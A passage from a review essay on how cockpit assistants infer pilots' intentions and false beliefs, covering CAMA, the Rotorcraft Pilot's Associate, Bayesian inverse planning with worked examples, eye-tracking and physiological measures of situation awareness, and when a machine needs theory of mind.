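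Ten German Air Force transport pilots tested CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998, each flying a full mission three times. The missions included bad weather, changing missile sites and an order to fly to a new destination. The pilots rated CAMA from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) on several questions, including whether they understood its actions and whether it made them aware of their own mistakes. Lenz and Onken report that the pilots thought it improved safety, efficiency and their chances of survival. In March 2000 the researchers also tested CAMA successfully in a research aircraft. The pilots' opinions are evidence that they would accept such an assistant, but not of how often it classified a deviation correctly.

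### Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army's programme was a five-year, $80 million project for a future attack and scout helicopter with a crew of two. It drew on the results of the Air Force's Pilot's Associate. Its software combined the library of tasks with a separate model of the aircraft and the battlefield. The Crew Intent Estimator compared the crew's actions with the mission plan, and if the crew seemed to have adopted a different plan, it changed the list of active tasks. Other software then chose which pages and symbols to display, where to put pop-up windows and how far to zoom the map.

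Miller describes a helicopter crew who come under small-arms fire that the aircraft's sensors cannot detect. The pilot starts to manoeuvre evasively, and the crew turn their weapons and use the radio. The estimator recognises these actions as the drill for an unexpected encounter with the enemy, although the machine has no other evidence of an enemy. The machine uses the crew's behaviour to correct its picture of the battlefield, whereas a simpler monitor might have classified that behaviour as a deviation from the plan.

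Four small illuminated buttons on each pilot's panel showed the mission phase the software had inferred and the inferred most important task of the pilot, the copilot and the assistant. A pilot could press the buttons to correct an inferred task. In CAMA, by contrast, the pilot influenced the inferred intention mainly by acting or entering a goal.

Four crews, eight pilots in all, tested the system in a Boeing simulator in February and March 1998. They averaged about 25 hours of training each. Every crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 1 to 1.5 hours, half with the assistant and half with the same advanced equipment but no assistant. The developers had implemented intent recognition for only one task, the drill for an unexpected encounter.

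Afterwards the pilots answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Correct recognition:** an average of 4.15, where 4 meant that the system "frequently" started the drill when it was appropriate.
- **False recognition:** an average of 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for starting the drill when the crew meant to continue past the threat.
- **Usefulness of the buttons:** averages from 4.0 to 4.4, where 4 meant "of considerable use", although some pilots complained of too little training with them.

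On a standard questionnaire, average workload fell from 57 points without the assistant to 46 with it. The pilots could turn off any of its display functions during the full missions, but none of them did. They apparently tolerated some wrong guesses, perhaps because these only led to an unsuitable display. They might be less forgiving of a system that moved the controls.

The ratings record the pilots' impressions, not a measured recognition rate. The system also started the drill automatically when its sensors detected an enemy, so a high score could partly reflect that trigger rather than an ability to infer intentions from behaviour. The fall in workload reflects the whole assistant, including its planning aids and software for combining sensor data. When Miller reported the results, the team was still analysing the crews' actual performance.

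The false recognitions are still informative. One improvement Miller considers necessary is a better way to distinguish the drill from a deliberate attack. A crew may make similar movements in both, but the drill is a reaction to a surprise, while the attack is part of their plan. Helicopter crews also perform tasks in a less regular order than fixed-wing crews, and Taylor and Reising report that this made it harder to offer plans that suited the situation.

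### The right plan and the wrong belief

An assistant can recognise a plan correctly and still miss the false belief behind it. Suppose the crew near the storm deliberately fly east of it because they believe the way is clear, but heavy rain has absorbed their radar beam and hidden a second storm behind the first. An assistant that relies on the same radar would correctly recognise the diversion, update the route and calculate the fuel, and so help the crew plan a flight into the second storm.

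If the assistant has weather data from another source, it can warn that the new route is unsafe. But it still cannot infer from the crew's actions whether they are unaware of the second storm or intend to turn again before they reach it, because they would act the same way in both cases until that turn.

On the Interflug A310, an assistant could have recognised from the captain's push that he wanted the nose down, without recognising that he thought the autopilot was off. Helping him push would then have worsened the conflict with the autopilot. The useful response would have been to tell him that the autopilot was still on, but to choose it the assistant would have had to recognise that he believed otherwise.

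Where a pilot has looked is some evidence of what the pilot knows. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, review an assistant called FETA that compares a pilot's gaze with recordings of 16 experienced airline pilots. If the pilot neglects an instrument for too long, FETA gives a spoken reminder such as "check speed". In a test with five pilots, the reminders made them look at the instruments more. The effect on their flying was mixed, and in easier scenarios they kept to their speed slightly less well. Later researchers greatly reduced unnecessary alerts by also checking the flight data to see whether the lapse mattered.

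A pilot who has not looked at a display probably does not know what it shows. Looking at a display is weaker evidence that a pilot understands it, because pilots can misunderstand what they see, as most did when the autopilot levelled off in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator flights.

### Assistants for a pilot flying alone

Interest in flying airliners with one pilot for some or all of a flight has led to a new group of assistants, though current rules do not permit such flights. Many estimate the pilot's workload, stress or attention, or track a procedure, but few try to recognise the pilot's whole plan. Causse and colleagues review several assistants tested in simulators, though some are older or not intended only for single-pilot flight.

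| Assistant | What it represents about the pilot | Pilots in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Shadow | How pilots usually decide whether to land or go around | 3 |
| HARVIS | Whether the pilot is monitoring the instruments normally | 7 |
| AdaptiveCoPilot | Mental workload, from a sensor that measures brain activity | 8 |
| FOCUS | Heart activity and attention to flight data | 5 |

Cognitive Shadow comes closest to handling disagreement. It learns to predict an individual pilot's decisions from 15 features of an approach to landing, and notifies the pilot when a new decision differs from its prediction. Its models of individual pilots predicted about 89 per cent of decisions, and a model of the group predicted all of them.

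The perfect score for the group came from only three pilots and may not hold for others. If the individual models are no more accurate in use than in testing, they will flag about one in nine of a pilot's normal decisions. Because they compare each pilot's decisions with that pilot's own habits, they will also miss bad habits and may flag good decisions made in unusual circumstances.

HARVIS uses rules from expert pilots to detect when an approach has become unsafe, and then suggests going around. In the test, the seven pilots made more accurate and timely decisions with it, but their overall workload did not fall significantly. HARVIS also tracks the pilot's eyes. If the pilot has been neglecting an abnormal flight parameter, the system directs their attention to it. The abnormal reading and the neglect together are better evidence that the pilot is unaware of the problem than either is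 alone.

In larger trials, researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, had 21 commercial pilots use an assistant called AIR-DA in several phases of simulated flight (DLR, 2025). CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that the researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, strategic decisions, workload and situational awareness, and asked how far they trusted the assistant. These measurements can show whether AIR-DA helps, but researchers would need a separate test to show whether it can tell a mistaken pilot from one who has a good reason to disagree.

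Other German projects mainly model the situation the pilot faces. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz's *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* studies a tool that gathers the facts a lone pilot needs to choose an airport after a failure. Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* describes another DLR system that makes recommendations during urgent events. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), 14 airline pilots tried a virtual co-pilot and a remote human co-pilot in a simulator. The project lead said pilots want a system that prepares and displays the information they need. An assistant can do this without inferring what the pilot believes.

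DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports the first flights with people on board for a digital co-pilot from the European project DARWIN. Several of these flights included simulated emergencies. The announcement gives the aims as lower workload and safe collaboration, and a successful flight does not by itself show that the system can resolve a disagreement.

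An assistant that acts by itself raises the question of authority more directly. In *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that takes over an incapacitated co-pilot's part in the checklist for an overheating engine. It tracks which items are complete but does not model the pilot's beliefs. Before each action, it displays a countdown, usually of 5 to 10 seconds, during which the pilot can stop it.

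Four professional pilots took part in two groups, one flying six scenarios and the other eight. They disliked the spoken messages, which could mask other important sounds, and their comments showed that the system's authority did not match the pilot's under existing procedures. Pilots who advised on the design had already said that turning off an engine was too important to leave to the assistant alone. A pilot who disagrees can stop the action during the countdown, but if the pilot does nothing, the assistant proceeds, whether the pilot agrees, has not noticed or cannot respond.

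## Estimating an operator's beliefs with probabilities

The program that Fouillard and colleagues applied to Flight 447 produced 903 explanations of the pilot's actions, with no indication of how likely each one was. A machine that has to respond during a flight needs that information. Cognitive scientists and roboticists obtain it by listing the combinations of beliefs and goals an operator might have and calculating how probable each one is, given what the operator has done.

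### Inverse planning

A planning program takes a belief and a goal as input and works out a sensible action. For example, if the belief is that high ground lies ahead and the goal is to clear it, the program outputs a climb. Inverse planning works backwards from an action to the beliefs and goals that would have made it sensible. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces the method to papers by Verma and Rao in 2005 and by Baker and colleagues from 2009 onwards. Researchers who use it also call it Bayesian theory of mind, because they propose it as an account of how people understand one another.

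The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(b, g | actions) ∝ P(actions | b, g) × P(b, g)

- **b** is what the operator believes, and **g** is the operator's goal.
- **P(b, g)** is the prior, the probability of this combination before the operator acts.
- **P(actions | b, g)** is the likelihood, the probability that an operator with this belief and goal would act as observed.
- **P(b, g | actions)** is the posterior, the probability of the combination once the actions are known.
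- **∝** means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every combination, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

An operator can be more or less sure of a belief. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) defines belief as a probability distribution over possible states of the world. Unlike Rushby's state machines, such a model can represent a pilot who is 80 per cent sure that the autopilot will level off.

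*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) describes planning as a cycle in which the agent observes the world, updates its beliefs, and chooses an action that suits those beliefs and its goal. The action changes the world, and the cycle repeats. Because the choice depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, an observer can invert the model to infer those beliefs from the agent's actions, even when the beliefs are false. If Sally walks to her basket when the marble is in Anne's box, the best explanation is that she wants the marble and believes it is in the basket.

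### Noisy rationality

The likelihood requires an assumption about how sensibly people act. If the model assumed that they always took the best action, a single slip would have a probability of zero and would rule out the correct explanation. Most researchers therefore assume that people usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(a | b, g) ∝ exp(β Q(a; b, g))

Here *a* is one of the available actions, and Q(a; b, g) is how good that action looks to an operator with belief *b* and goal *g*, assuming the operator continues sensibly afterwards. The exponential function exp makes each value positive, and dividing by the total for all available actions gives probabilities. β, which is zero or more, represents how consistently the operator picks the better action. Some papers use a negative cost instead of Q, and others use a "temperature" equal to 1/β.

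Suppose a pilot can either level off now or continue to descend. A pilot who is aware of a ridge values levelling off one unit more than continuing, and a pilot who is unaware of it values continuing one unit more.

| β | Probability that the aware pilot levels off | How many times likelier the unaware pilot is to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | about 22,000 |

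When β is 0, both pilots choose at random, so a continued descent is no evidence of what they believe. When β is 10, one moment of continued descent is almost conclusive evidence that the pilot is unaware, even though an aware pilot may just be slow to react. A designer therefore has to estimate β from how operators behave.

The values also change during the descent. An aware pilot risks almost nothing by waiting a few seconds while far from the ridge, so continuing to descend is weak evidence that the pilot is unaware. It becomes strong evidence close to the ridge, where waiting is very dangerous. Auto GCAS relies on this when it waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain, although its software doesn't calculate probabilities.

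In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this kind of model with human judgement. They showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot working together in a maze so that the human could pick up one of four coloured gems, and asked them which gems were likely to be the goal. The participants' average judgements correlated closely with the model's probabilities, at 0.925 when they saw only the actions and 0.965 when they also read an instruction from the human to the robot. The researchers had chosen the temperature that gave the best match. The model estimated goals rather than beliefs, and its agreement with human observers is weaker evidence than success in predicting what pilots know would be.

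### The terrain example in numbers

For simplicity, we assume that the pilot descending towards high ground is either aware or unaware of the terrain. This leaves out cases where the pilot is incapacitated or correctly believes there is no ridge. The machine sounds a caution, and the pilot does not react within five seconds or glance at the terrain display. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Unaware | Aware |
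|---|---|---|
| Probability before the caution | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood of no reaction within five seconds | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| **Probability after no reaction** | **0.40** | **0.60** |
| Likelihood of no glance at the display | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| **Probability after no glance** | **0.64** | **0.36** |

Nine pilots in ten were aware to begin with, and an unaware pilot is six times as likely as an aware one to ignore the caution. A pilot who ignores it is therefore still more likely to be aware, with a 0.40 probability of being unaware. The pilot's failure to look at the display then raises that probability above 0.5. If the pilot had looked, it would have fallen to 0.16.

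The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent given the pilot's state. Among unaware pilots, those who fail to react to the caution must be as likely to glance at the display as those who react, and the same must hold among aware pilots. This is doubtful because a pilot busy with a radio call may neither react nor glance, whether or not they know about the ridge. If every pilot who fails to react also fails to glance, the missing glance adds no information and the probability stays at 0.40.

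A designer could measure these likelihoods in a simulator or derive them from the noisy-rationality rule, but errors in them would cause errors in the result. Whether 0.64 is high enough to justify taking control also depends on how serious each possible mistake would be.

### One action, many explanations

Inverse planning has a more basic difficulty than finding the right numbers. The same action can fit many pairs of belief and goal, including these three for the continued descent:

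| Pilot | Belief | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | There is no ridge on this path | Descend to the assigned altitude |
| Waiting | There is a ridge, but it is still some way off | Descend a little further, then level off |
| Relying on the autopilot | There is a ridge, and the autopilot will level off above it | Clear the ridge without touching the controls |

All three pilots leave the controls alone. If the three explanations make this equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities exactly where they were:

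P(b₁, g₁ | a) / P(b₂, g₂ | a) = P(b₁, g₁) / P(b₂, g₂)

The machine's conclusion then comes entirely from its prior. Watching the pilot do nothing for longer doesn't help until the moment when a pilot who was waiting to level off would have done so.

Treating either the belief or the goal as known can reduce the ambiguity, and CAMA's designers treated the goal as known. An airliner's flight plan and clearances make its crew's goal easier to guess than most people's, but only until the crew decide to divert.

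What a person says can help distinguish between explanations that fit their actions equally well. In one of Ying and colleagues' mazes, the human could reach the green gem directly but could reach the others only if the robot unlocked a door. At first, the actions gave observers almost no reason to favour one gem as the human's goal. When the human asked the robot to unlock the blue door, participants and the model favoured the yellow and blue gems, which were closest to that door.

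A machine can also look for the evidence it lacks. *Inferring and Conveying Intentionality* (Jha and Rushby, 2022) represents an intention as a set of logical rules and infers the rules from demonstrations. In its example, an agent on a grid must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it steps in blue water, it must also dry itself on a brown tile before recharging. Demonstrations that never cross the water reveal only the rule about lava and recharging. When a rival set of rules is nearly as probable as the best one, Jha and Rushby propose that the observer act out the rival, so that the demonstrator can recognise the misunderstanding and give more examples. An aircraft cannot safely act out a wrong guess about a descent, but it could ask the pilot. Time is also a constraint, since the program took about 95 seconds to infer the full set of rules even on this small grid.

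In a crew, a co-pilot may continue a descent out of deference to the captain, which adds another possible explanation for the action. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard models explain joint actions by each person's own preferences, and extends these models to include the relationship between the people. Each such addition increases the number of explanations the machine must compare. *AutoToM* (2025) describes software that proposes and adjusts a model for each situation, so no one has to specify it by hand. The software was tested on theory-of-mind benchmark questions, not on operators at work.

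### The lunar lander study

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred people's false beliefs about how a machine responds, then changed the machine's response to match those beliefs. They used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners find the controls unintuitive and often crash.

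The researchers assumed that the players' actions were sensible for the physics they believed in, even if they were poor choices for the game's real physics. The method has three steps:

1. The program records players attempting landings whose goals it knows.
2. It searches for the physics under which their actions would have been closest to sensible, using the noisy-rationality rule.
3. When a player later presses a control, the program works out where the player expects the craft to go, and applies the control that will take it there under the real physics.

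In symbols, if the player's command is *h* and the current state is *s*, the program chooses the action *a* that minimises

D( T_believed(next state | s, h) ‖ T_real(next state | s, a) )

T_believed gives the probability of each next state according to the player's inferred beliefs, and T_real gives it according to the game. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

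The researchers first tested the method on simulated players that they had programmed with false beliefs. One of these players steered as if objects had no inertia, and the program correctly inferred that belief. Twelve people then each practised for 9 to 18 rounds before playing 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants.

The program inferred that the participants were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which fits the researchers' observation that participants seemed to underestimate gravity. With assistance, they had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. They also changed controls much more often, at 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Although the assistance changed their inputs, their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their agreement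 with "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

This was an early result, and the experiment compared the assistance only with no assistance. The assisted lander moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, so simply weakening every command might have helped just as much. The researchers also had no independent record of what the participants believed. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but cannot plan fast enough may play as if the game were slower, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning capacity could explain such behaviour.

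The researchers also encountered the ambiguity between belief and goal. If the data cover attempts at only one landing site, every action is consistent with the player expecting any control to lead straight to that site. They therefore used nine sites. In their simulations, they also tried favouring beliefs close to the real physics, which helped in some cases. They report that the program usually cannot learn the correct beliefs when the goals are also unknown.

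The method might have made the Interflug A310's autopilot disconnect when the captain pushed on the column, because he expected the push to do that. But the program had 45 unassisted rounds from each player to learn from, while the autopilot had only the captain's push. The method would also not help a pilot who understands the controls but has a false belief about the terrain. It would carry out that pilot's intention more accurately and could fly the aircraft into the ridge.

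Later researchers questioned the study's assumption that an operator's beliefs stay fixed. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian and Tomizuka (2023) model how people's beliefs about a robot change with experience, and plan the robot's actions to influence what people learn. They report that this can help, but describe influencing human learning as an open problem. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), people steered a robot arm that inferred their task. They behaved differently when the system showed them what it had learned, so the researchers revised their model of the human to account for this. Combining this feedback with the revised model improved performance and users' impressions. A cockpit display that shows the pilot the machine's estimate could likewise change the behaviour the estimate is based on.

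### Evidence from the eyes and body

Even when a pilot doesn't touch the controls, eye movements, heart rate and brain activity provide evidence of what the pilot believes. Researchers use these signals to estimate situation awareness, which they divide into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. A pilot with all three would see the ridge on the display, understand that the aircraft's path leads into it, and predict when the aircraft will reach it.

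*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) tested all three levels. Thirty-one people, seven of whom had flown an aircraft, performed simulated flight tasks while wearing six types of sensor. The researchers paused the simulation 12 times, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fuel tank was filling or emptying. They then tried to predict the scores from the sensor data.

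They report the results as Q², which measures how well a model predicts data it has not seen. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for overall awareness. The sensors gave some information about how much a person knew overall, but almost none about whether they understood what they saw. This is a serious gap for resolving disagreements over control, because a pilot can notice what the autopilot is doing without understanding why, as happened in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator flights.

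Eye movements are the most reliable of these signals, according to a systematic review of 25 studies that Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*. The evidence for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, is promising but limited. Heart rate and skin conductance respond to workload and stress, but their connection with awareness is less clear. Sekkati and colleagues add that a single type of signal rarely predicts awareness well and that some studies had fewer than 20 participants. Eye tracking mainly measures perception, as *Measuring Situation Awareness* also concludes from earlier reviews.

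A glance is imperfect evidence even of what someone has perceived. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) explains that the simplest systems check whether a driver's gaze falls on an object. But drivers detect most objects in their peripheral vision, and can look straight at something without taking it in. In the terrain example, the 0.3 is above 0 because some aware pilots do not glance at the display, and the 0.8 is below 1 because some unaware pilots do.

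Other recent experiments estimate something narrower than awareness, or test people in a different setting:

- **Emergency care.** Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Will You Be Aware?*, used eye movements to classify people's awareness of simulated incidents while they performed CPR with guidance from an augmented-reality headset. Their model was 83.0 per cent accurate. More aware participants made larger and faster eye movements and looked less at the virtual guidance.
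- **Resuming control of a car.** Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, used eye data from the five seconds before drivers resumed control of an automated car in a simulator, and tried to predict their reaction times. Only 108 of the 168 trials were valid. A system in a real car would also have to cope with drivers whose data are unusable.
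- **Drivers' abilities.** A model in *Highly automated driving* predicted whether drivers would resume control successfully from tests of their attention and mental control. It was right in 70.8 per cent of cases but caught only 60.4 per cent of the failures. Such tests could help set a driver's prior, but cannot show what that driver has noticed.
- **Pilots' mental state.** *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* lists earlier EEG experiments in flight simulators. One classifier distinguished fatigue, high workload, distraction and a normal state in seven pilots with 75 per cent accuracy. Another distinguished normal, low-workload and high-workload states in ten pilots with 86.13 per cent accuracy.

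A distracted or overloaded pilot is more likely to have missed something, but these classifiers cannot identify what. Nor can detectors of attentional tunnelling, which Tessier and Dehais observed together with perseveration, a tendency to persist with a task one should abandon. Régis, Dehais, Tessier and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier to recognise attentional tunnelling from eye movements and physiological signals. An alert from such a detector would be a reason to raise the probability that the pilot has missed the terrain caution, and to doubt that the pilot would notice a second alarm.

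*Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) goes further and describes a system that estimates the content of a driver's false belief, with the aim of reducing unnecessary collision warnings. If the driver has not looked at another vehicle, the system assumes the driver expects it to continue at a constant velocity. It then estimates how risky the situation seems to the driver. If the car in front brakes while the driver is looking away, the system can represent both the braking car and the driver's belief that the car is still moving at its old speed. A similar cockpit system could assume that a pilot who has not checked the mode display still believes the autopilot is in the last mode they saw.

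High accuracy would not make any of these detectors conclusive by itself. Suppose a cockpit detector correctly classified 83 per cent of aware pilots and 83 per cent of unaware ones. If 10 per cent of pilots were unaware, as in the terrain example, the probability that a pilot it flagged was really unaware would be

(0.10 × 0.83) / (0.10 × 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.17) = 0.35

About two in three of the detector's alerts would concern pilots who already knew about the ridge. If the detector flagged a pilot who had already failed to react to the caution, the probability that the pilot didn't know about the ridge would rise from 0.40 to 0.76, provided the two signs were independent.

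## How much theory of mind the machine needs

A machine that estimates a 0.64 probability that the pilot is unaware of a ridge is attributing to the pilot a belief that the machine treats as false. This simple form of theory of mind needs sensors, computation and a lot of testing. Auto GCAS has saved pilots without modelling their beliefs, so a designer needs a reason to think the extra work is worthwhile.

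### The argument

The case for theory of mind has four steps:

1. The right response to a disagreement over control depends on what the operator believes and intends.
2. The machine cannot read those beliefs and intentions off the operator's control inputs.
3. It therefore has to represent the operator's beliefs, including any that differ from its own.
4. Representing such beliefs, and predicting behaviour from them, is theory of mind.

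Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, reaches this conclusion for aircraft flown by one pilot, with software in the co-pilot's place. He observes that explainable AI researchers usually assume a neutral listener who only needs to hear the machine's reasons, whereas a pilot in an emergency is often fixed on a wrong idea. He wants the software to model the pilot's beliefs and run fault diagnosis on that model. The software would look for the mistaken belief, much as it would look for a broken sensor, and choose an explanation that addresses the mistake. Fouillard and colleagues ran a similar search on Flight 447, but they did so for investigators, years after the crash.

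Rushby's example is Air India flight 855. Telling its captain to roll right would have contradicted his faulty attitude indicator, but a message that the indicator had failed would have given him a reason to stop trusting it. Even that message might not have worked, because other crew members tried to point out the mistake, according to Alves and colleagues.

### Fixed rules and direct questions

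The right response does not always depend on the operator's beliefs. With Auto GCAS, for example, unaware and unconscious pilots need the same climb. But its designers had to find a moment when that difference no longer matters, and many conflicts have no such moment. When the Interflug captain pushed against his autopilot over Moscow, the problem was that he believed it was off, and there was no standard escape manoeuvre to fly.

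Fixed rules can also rest on crude assumptions. Alves and colleagues point out that cockpit alerts assume a pilot who is always vigilant and knows the automation's mode logic completely. A human colleague would notice if the pilot was tired or busy and change how they passed on the information.

A simpler way to learn what a pilot believes is to ask. Alves and colleagues draft requirements for a machine crew member that does this. If the pilot calls for speed brakes when the aircraft is flying too fast to deploy them, the machine explains the problem and asks whether the pilot is sure. Alves and colleagues also want pilots to be able to record that they disagree, as well as override the machine, so that engineers can study the disagreement later.

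Asking the pilot works well when there is time and the pilot knows the answer, but it works badly for false beliefs, because a mistaken pilot will sincerely give the wrong answer. If the autopilot had asked the Interflug captain whether he wanted to fly manually, he would have said that he already was. That answer would have been useful only to a machine that could recognise it as evidence of a false belief.

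The pilot may also fail to hear the question. Alves and colleagues describe a Boeing 737 crew practising an unfamiliar satellite-guided approach to Jacksonville. The captain accidentally switched the autopilot into a mode in which it follows the control wheel. When the first officer told him the mode had changed, he did not respond. The aircraft descended to about 1,700 feet where the chart required 2,600, while the first officer told him several times to stop descending and climb. The crew abandoned the approach only after an air traffic controller also alerted them.

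The first officer had an ordinary human theory of mind and gave the right message early, so the case is also a reason not to expect too much of a machine with the same ability. Identifying the pilot's false belief does not help if the pilot is too absorbed to take in the correction.

### Cheap cues and transparent machines

Some apparent mind-reading does not require representing minds. Gurney describes an experiment in which people responded faster when a figure on the screen had the same view as they did. Psychologists took this as evidence that people automatically adopt others' perspectives, until other researchers replaced the figure with an arrow and got the same result. Cecilia Heyes uses the term "submentalising" for general-purpose mechanisms, such as following a pointer, that produce the effects of theory of mind with less computation.

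A cockpit monitor can do the same. It needs only a timer and an eye tracker to remind pilots to check the speed when they have gone too long without looking at it. Sometimes the monitor needs no information about the pilot. In another incident that Alves and colleagues recount, both pilots of a Q400 turboprop were busy with thunderstorms and a bad radio frequency and forgot to reset their altimeters during a climb, which left an error of roughly 800 feet. Software could have caught this by comparing the altimeter setting with the correct one.

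Such cues fail when they do not match what the operator believes. Suppose a pilot has not looked at the terrain display but has just discussed the ridge with a controller. A gaze monitor would treat the pilot as unaware of the ridge, while a machine that represented beliefs and could process the conversation would not. A designer who expects few such cases should prefer the cue, because it costs less and is easier to test.

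Another proposal is to make the machine easier for the pilot to understand and leave the theory of mind to the human. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's criticism of automation that "grabs the controls" while people watch passively. She wants teams in which humans and machines depend on each other and the machine's behaviour is explainable.

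Alves and colleagues support explanation but distinguish transparency from justification. Transparency, in their usage, reveals the algorithm and its parameters, which is of little use to a pilot. Justification gives a reason in human terms, such as "I saw this event in this context, so I took this action". They warn that too much or too little information can widen the gap between the pilot's picture and the machine's. Someone therefore has to judge what the pilot is missing. A designer can do this in advance for a mode display, with pilots in general in mind, as Rushby did with his state machines, but a machine explaining its actions in an emergency has to do it for one pilot.

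Sharing information may also fail to resolve a disagreement. Alves and colleagues cite a study of incident reports that sorted breakdowns between pilots into three kinds: those where the parties expected different actions, those where they had different information, and those where they had the same information but judged it differently. The third kind was significantly harder to resolve. A transparent display can supply missing facts, but two parties can look at the same weather radar and still disagree about whether to fly on.

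These objections narrow the argument. A machine needs theory of mind when the right response depends on the operator's beliefs, there is still time to adjust that response, and no simpler cue or question would reveal those beliefs.

### Four capacities in the cockpit

Theory of mind comes in degrees. In the table, B_M means "the machine believes", B_P means "the pilot believes", K_M means "the machine knows" and K_P means "the pilot knows". The letter *r* stands for "there is a ridge ahead", *h* for "the autopilot is holding altitude" and *c* for "the pilot has control".

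| Capacity | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Tracking what the pilot has seen | None needed: a record of displays and glances |
| Attributing a false belief about the world | B_M r and B_M B_P ¬r |
| Attributing a false belief about the machine | B_M ¬h and B_M B_P h |
| Common knowledge of who has control | K_P c, K_M c, K_P K_M c, K_M K_P c, and so on without end |

A record of what the pilot has seen is enough to decide when to give an alert. If the autopilot changes mode and the pilot has not looked at the mode display since, the machine can repeat the announcement. The record does not show which mode the pilot believes the autopilot is in, so it does not help the machine choose between messages.

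Attributing a false belief about the world to the pilot does help, because the machine can then supply the missing fact. It can also look for the source of the error. Alves and colleagues imagine a pilot working from an out-of-date manual while the machine has the current one. A machine that detected this could show the pilot which procedure had changed, instead of treating each action as a separate mistake.

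When a pilot is wrong about what the automation is doing, the machine has to model a belief about itself, such as "she thinks I am holding altitude". On Asiana flight 214, the captain believed that the autothrottle was on. A low-speed warning is a poor way to correct that belief, because a pilot who trusts the autothrottle may wait for it to add power. It would be more useful to tell the pilot that the autothrottle is not controlling the speed. Alves and colleagues use this flight to describe what a better cockpit would do. It would infer from the pilot's behaviour that the pilot's mental model no longer matched the aircraft, identify the gap and correct it. If time was short and the crew did not respond, it would act. This is a goal, and they do not describe a system that achieves it.

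Common knowledge looks the most demanding, because it requires an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. If the machine displays "you have control", the pilot may miss it. If the pilot acknowledges the message, the machine knows that the pilot knows, but the pilot may be unsure whether the acknowledgement got through. Each further reply needs its own confirmation. Human pilots end the series with a spoken routine, "your airplane" and "my airplane", which both hear at once.

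A machine can follow the same routine without reasoning about beliefs. Rushby criticises current automation for doing less than this, since it can disconnect without warning in a difficult situation and leave the pilot to cope. Alves and colleagues suggest that a simple monitor could check that, at every moment, either the human or the machine has accepted responsibility for flying. An explicit handover would have exposed the Interflug captain's mistake without anyone having to infer it from the force on the column.

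### Shared intentionality

Two crew members can agree on who is flying and still be following different plans. Shared intentionality is the ability to work together on common goals and plans. Jha and Rushby describe how one person, Alice, might create it with another, Bob. Alice reduces her plan to a short description and conveys it by demonstration, mime or language. To choose a description that Bob can use, she must consider what he already knows and how he sees the situation. Bob then fills in the details and acts towards the same goal.

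In *On Computational Mechanisms for Shared Intentionality and Speculation on Rationality and Consciousness*, Rushby (2023) tries to derive the basic mechanisms that computational agents without language would need for shared intentionality. He speculates that the same mechanisms explain human rationality and some aspects of consciousness. However, a machine crew member might not need to be conscious to share a plan. In *Technology and Consciousness*, Rushby and Sanchez (2018) raise the possibility that people need consciousness to build shared intentionality but that technology could achieve the same result by other means, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

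Jha and Rushby's grid-world program gives part of the idea a mathematical form. The program's logical rules are useful here because an agent can combine them. A crew's intentions to stay clear of terrain and to pass east of a storm, for example, could be joined into a single rule, which is hard to do with the numerical scores that most such programs learn. To decide whether it has understood, the program compares two candidate intentions, φ and φ′, given the demonstrations X:

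D(φ, φ′) = log [ P(φ | X) / P(φ′ | X) ]

When D is close to zero, the machine should seek clarification. In the cockpit, it might need to ask whether the crew will rejoin their route after the storm or have abandoned it.

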